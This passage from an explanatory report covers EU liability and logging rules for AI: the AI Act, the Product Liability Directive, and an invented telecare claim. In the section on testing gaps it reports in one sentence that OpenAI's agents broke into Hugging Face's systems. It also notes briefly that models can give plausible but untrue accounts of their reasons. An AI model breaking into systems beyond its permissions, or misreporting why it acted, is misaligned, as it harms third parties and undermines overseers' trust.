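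The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, including any hosted model. It must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This could move a company's accountability horizon one step further along the chain, but a small buyer will have little say over what a large model company agrees to.

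The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An unannounced update to a hosted model could fit this definition. It is unclear whether the model company would then become the provider of every high-risk system built on that model.

The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most systems already on sale when the duties begin will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design,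 so companies have a reason to release products early.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. This is similar to the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues favour, but the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

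The new directive expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable for the software's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can be expected to use the product, whether it keeps learning and what it connects to. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. A better version does not in itself make the older one defective.

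The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to connect, and so is the component's maker. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a reading of the directive in which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning is beyond its manufacturer's control. This reading is hard to reconcile with the adopted definition, under which a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, and a company that hosts its own model can always do so.

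Claimants who present enough facts to make their case plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with evidence such as a file of token probabilities.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is typical of such defects, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

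When proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Under the directive's preamble, the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make proof harder. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but a company that cannot explain its own model may struggle to do so.

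### How far member states have got

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service on or after that day. The original text set the start date one day later, but the EU corrected it in May.

In late summer, three of the 27 member states had finished writing the Product Liability Directive into national law, 12 had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no visible progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The three were Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Slovakia has since joined them, but at the end of November Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung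 des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas' *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

Several states will therefore probably miss the deadline. People usually cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country puts it into national law, so some claimants may have to use the old rules in the meantime. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively.

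National versions of the directive also differ. Reed Smith finds that Finland and Sweden propose wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. Finland also rejects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, while Germany generally keeps it.

### An invented claim under both laws

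Suppose a telecare company in Slovakia gives elderly customers an alarm button and sorts their calls with a program from a Slovak software company. The program, which uses a language model hosted by an American company, goes on sale in January 2028. According to its instructions, it recognises 98% of urgent calls.

On 3 May the model company updates the model without changing its name. On 10 May a customer falls and presses the button, and the program rates her call as routine. Help arrives nine hours later, and the delay causes her a serious injury. She consults a lawyer in January 2029.

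| Company | Records it must keep | Can she sue it under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Telecare company | Logs it controls, for at least six months | Probably not, unless it sold the program under its own name or substantially modified it |
| Software company | Logs it controls, for at least six months; technical documents for 10 years | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Model company | Documents on the model's training and testing, but no log of each request under Article 12 | Yes, as the maker of a component, if the model made the program defective |

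The AI Act gives her no right to these records, but she can complain to the national authority, which can inspect them. Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose the records it has. The directive does not provide for orders against companies outside the case, so she should sue both the software company and the model company.

By January 2029 the companies may lawfully have deleted the logs from May. The directive gives her three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and whom to sue, but the AI Act requires companies to keep logs for a minimum of only six months. A company that had deleted its logs could argue that it had nothing left to disclose and that the court should therefore not presume a defect. Her lawyer would have done better to ask for the logs within weeks of the accident. She would be in a stronger position if the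 program had never been able to keep the required logs, because the directive's preamble includes missing logging among the safety breaches that lead to a presumption of defect.

Suppose that the software company's monitoring data survive and show that the share of urgent calls the program missed rose from 2% to 6% after the update. This supports her claim that the program was defective, since it was worse than its instructions declared. The companies could reply that the old version also missed some urgent calls and might have missed hers. For every 100 urgent calls, the new version misses 6, and the old one would have missed at most 2 of those. The share of the new version's misses that the old one would have caught is therefore at least

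(6 − 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 67%

so the update probably made the difference. If the rate had risen only to 3%, the same calculation would give at least 33%, which would not settle the matter. An expert could then replay her call on the old version, if the model company still had it and someone had kept the exact input.

If the update was within a company's control, that company could not defend itself by showing that the program worked well in January. The update was within the model company's control because that company made it. The software company's control includes updates it "authorises or consents to", and it has arguably consented if its contract lets the model company change the model at will. The model company could still escape liability by proving that the program's design caused the defect, for example because the software company's prompt told the model to rate few calls as urgent.

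If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. Disclaimers do not affect her claim under the directive. She could also sue the telecare company under national law for negligence or breach of contract, but the directive's presumptions would not apply.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases in which claimants have to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that if a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care.

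The proposal also included a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, claimants would have had to prove that the defendant had broken a relevant law, that its negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states' governments, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

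The Product Liability Directive has similar tools but covers fewer kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, or loss of non-professional data. They can also recover financial losses that result from one of these harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan as a company that leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses them money.

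Neither Moffatt's overpriced ticket nor Mobley's rejected applications would qualify for compensation under the directive. The student wrongly flagged by exam-proctoring software could not normally claim compensation either, but would benefit from the AI Act's logging rules, because the Act treats detecting cheating as a high-risk use.

Such people can still sue under national contract, negligence and discrimination law. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, but the applicant has to obtain those facts. For someone like Mobley, the most useful part of the withdrawn proposal would have been the court's power to order disclosure. The proposal would not have created a new right to damages.

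EU law also leaves a gap for harm caused during testing. The AI Act largely excludes testing before release, and the Product Liability Directive does not hold a manufacturer liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face could not have used the directive anyway, because it does not compensate companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that covers testing and development. Socialist members want the withdrawn AI Liability Directive back.

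Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a complete set of rules. This is a reasonable argument against more duties for developers, but it does not address the call for compensation, because the Act gives injured people no right to damages.

### Cost, missing reasons and divided responsibility

The objection to cost has changed the law more than any other, since it helped to bring about the Digital Omnibus. Judging by Nian and colleagues' tests, writing the logs is probably a small part of that cost. Reed Smith's advice to companies suggests that more of the work is in finding records of design, testing and updates, collecting them quickly and explaining them to a court. Without such records, however, the injured person bears most of the cost of an investigation.

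Careful monitoring can also harm a company because, as Reed and colleagues point out, detailed records give regulators evidence for penalties, while a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The Product Liability Directive reduces the incentive to monitor little, because a product is presumed defective if the company withholds evidence or sells it without the required logging. But a company may be able to comply with Article 12 by keeping sparse logs and deleting them after six months.

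A log can show that a program rated a call as routine without showing why. Reed and colleagues note that a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, who may know little more than they do about how the decision was made.

The audit trails that Ojewale and colleagues propose would at least record human reasons, such as why a manager approved an update. Article 12 does not expressly require this. The missing reasons matter less for compensation. The telecare customer has to show that the program was not safe enough, and she can use its error rate to do so without knowing why the model misjudged her call.

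Reed and colleagues also argue that detailed process rules turn compliance into box-ticking, and that a developer's general documents cannot predict the risks of each use. A bank in Frankfurt and another in London may face different risks from the same model. Requirements to declare a system's accuracy and monitor it after sale partly answer these objections, because both require the provider to measure how well the system works.

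Their main concern is that knowledge and control are spread along the supply chain, so placing every duty on one company makes it responsible for things it could not have known about or prevented. They would leave the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI, but give its suppliers duties that reflect what each knows and controls. Microsoft helped fund the research, though the proposal would increase the duties of companies like Microsoft.

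Injured people can recover full compensation from any liable company, so they do not have to work out each company's share of the blame. The companies must still divide the loss among themselves. In the telecare example, the software company might have to pay for harm caused by an update it did not make or even know about. How much it could recover from the model company would depend on their contract and national law.
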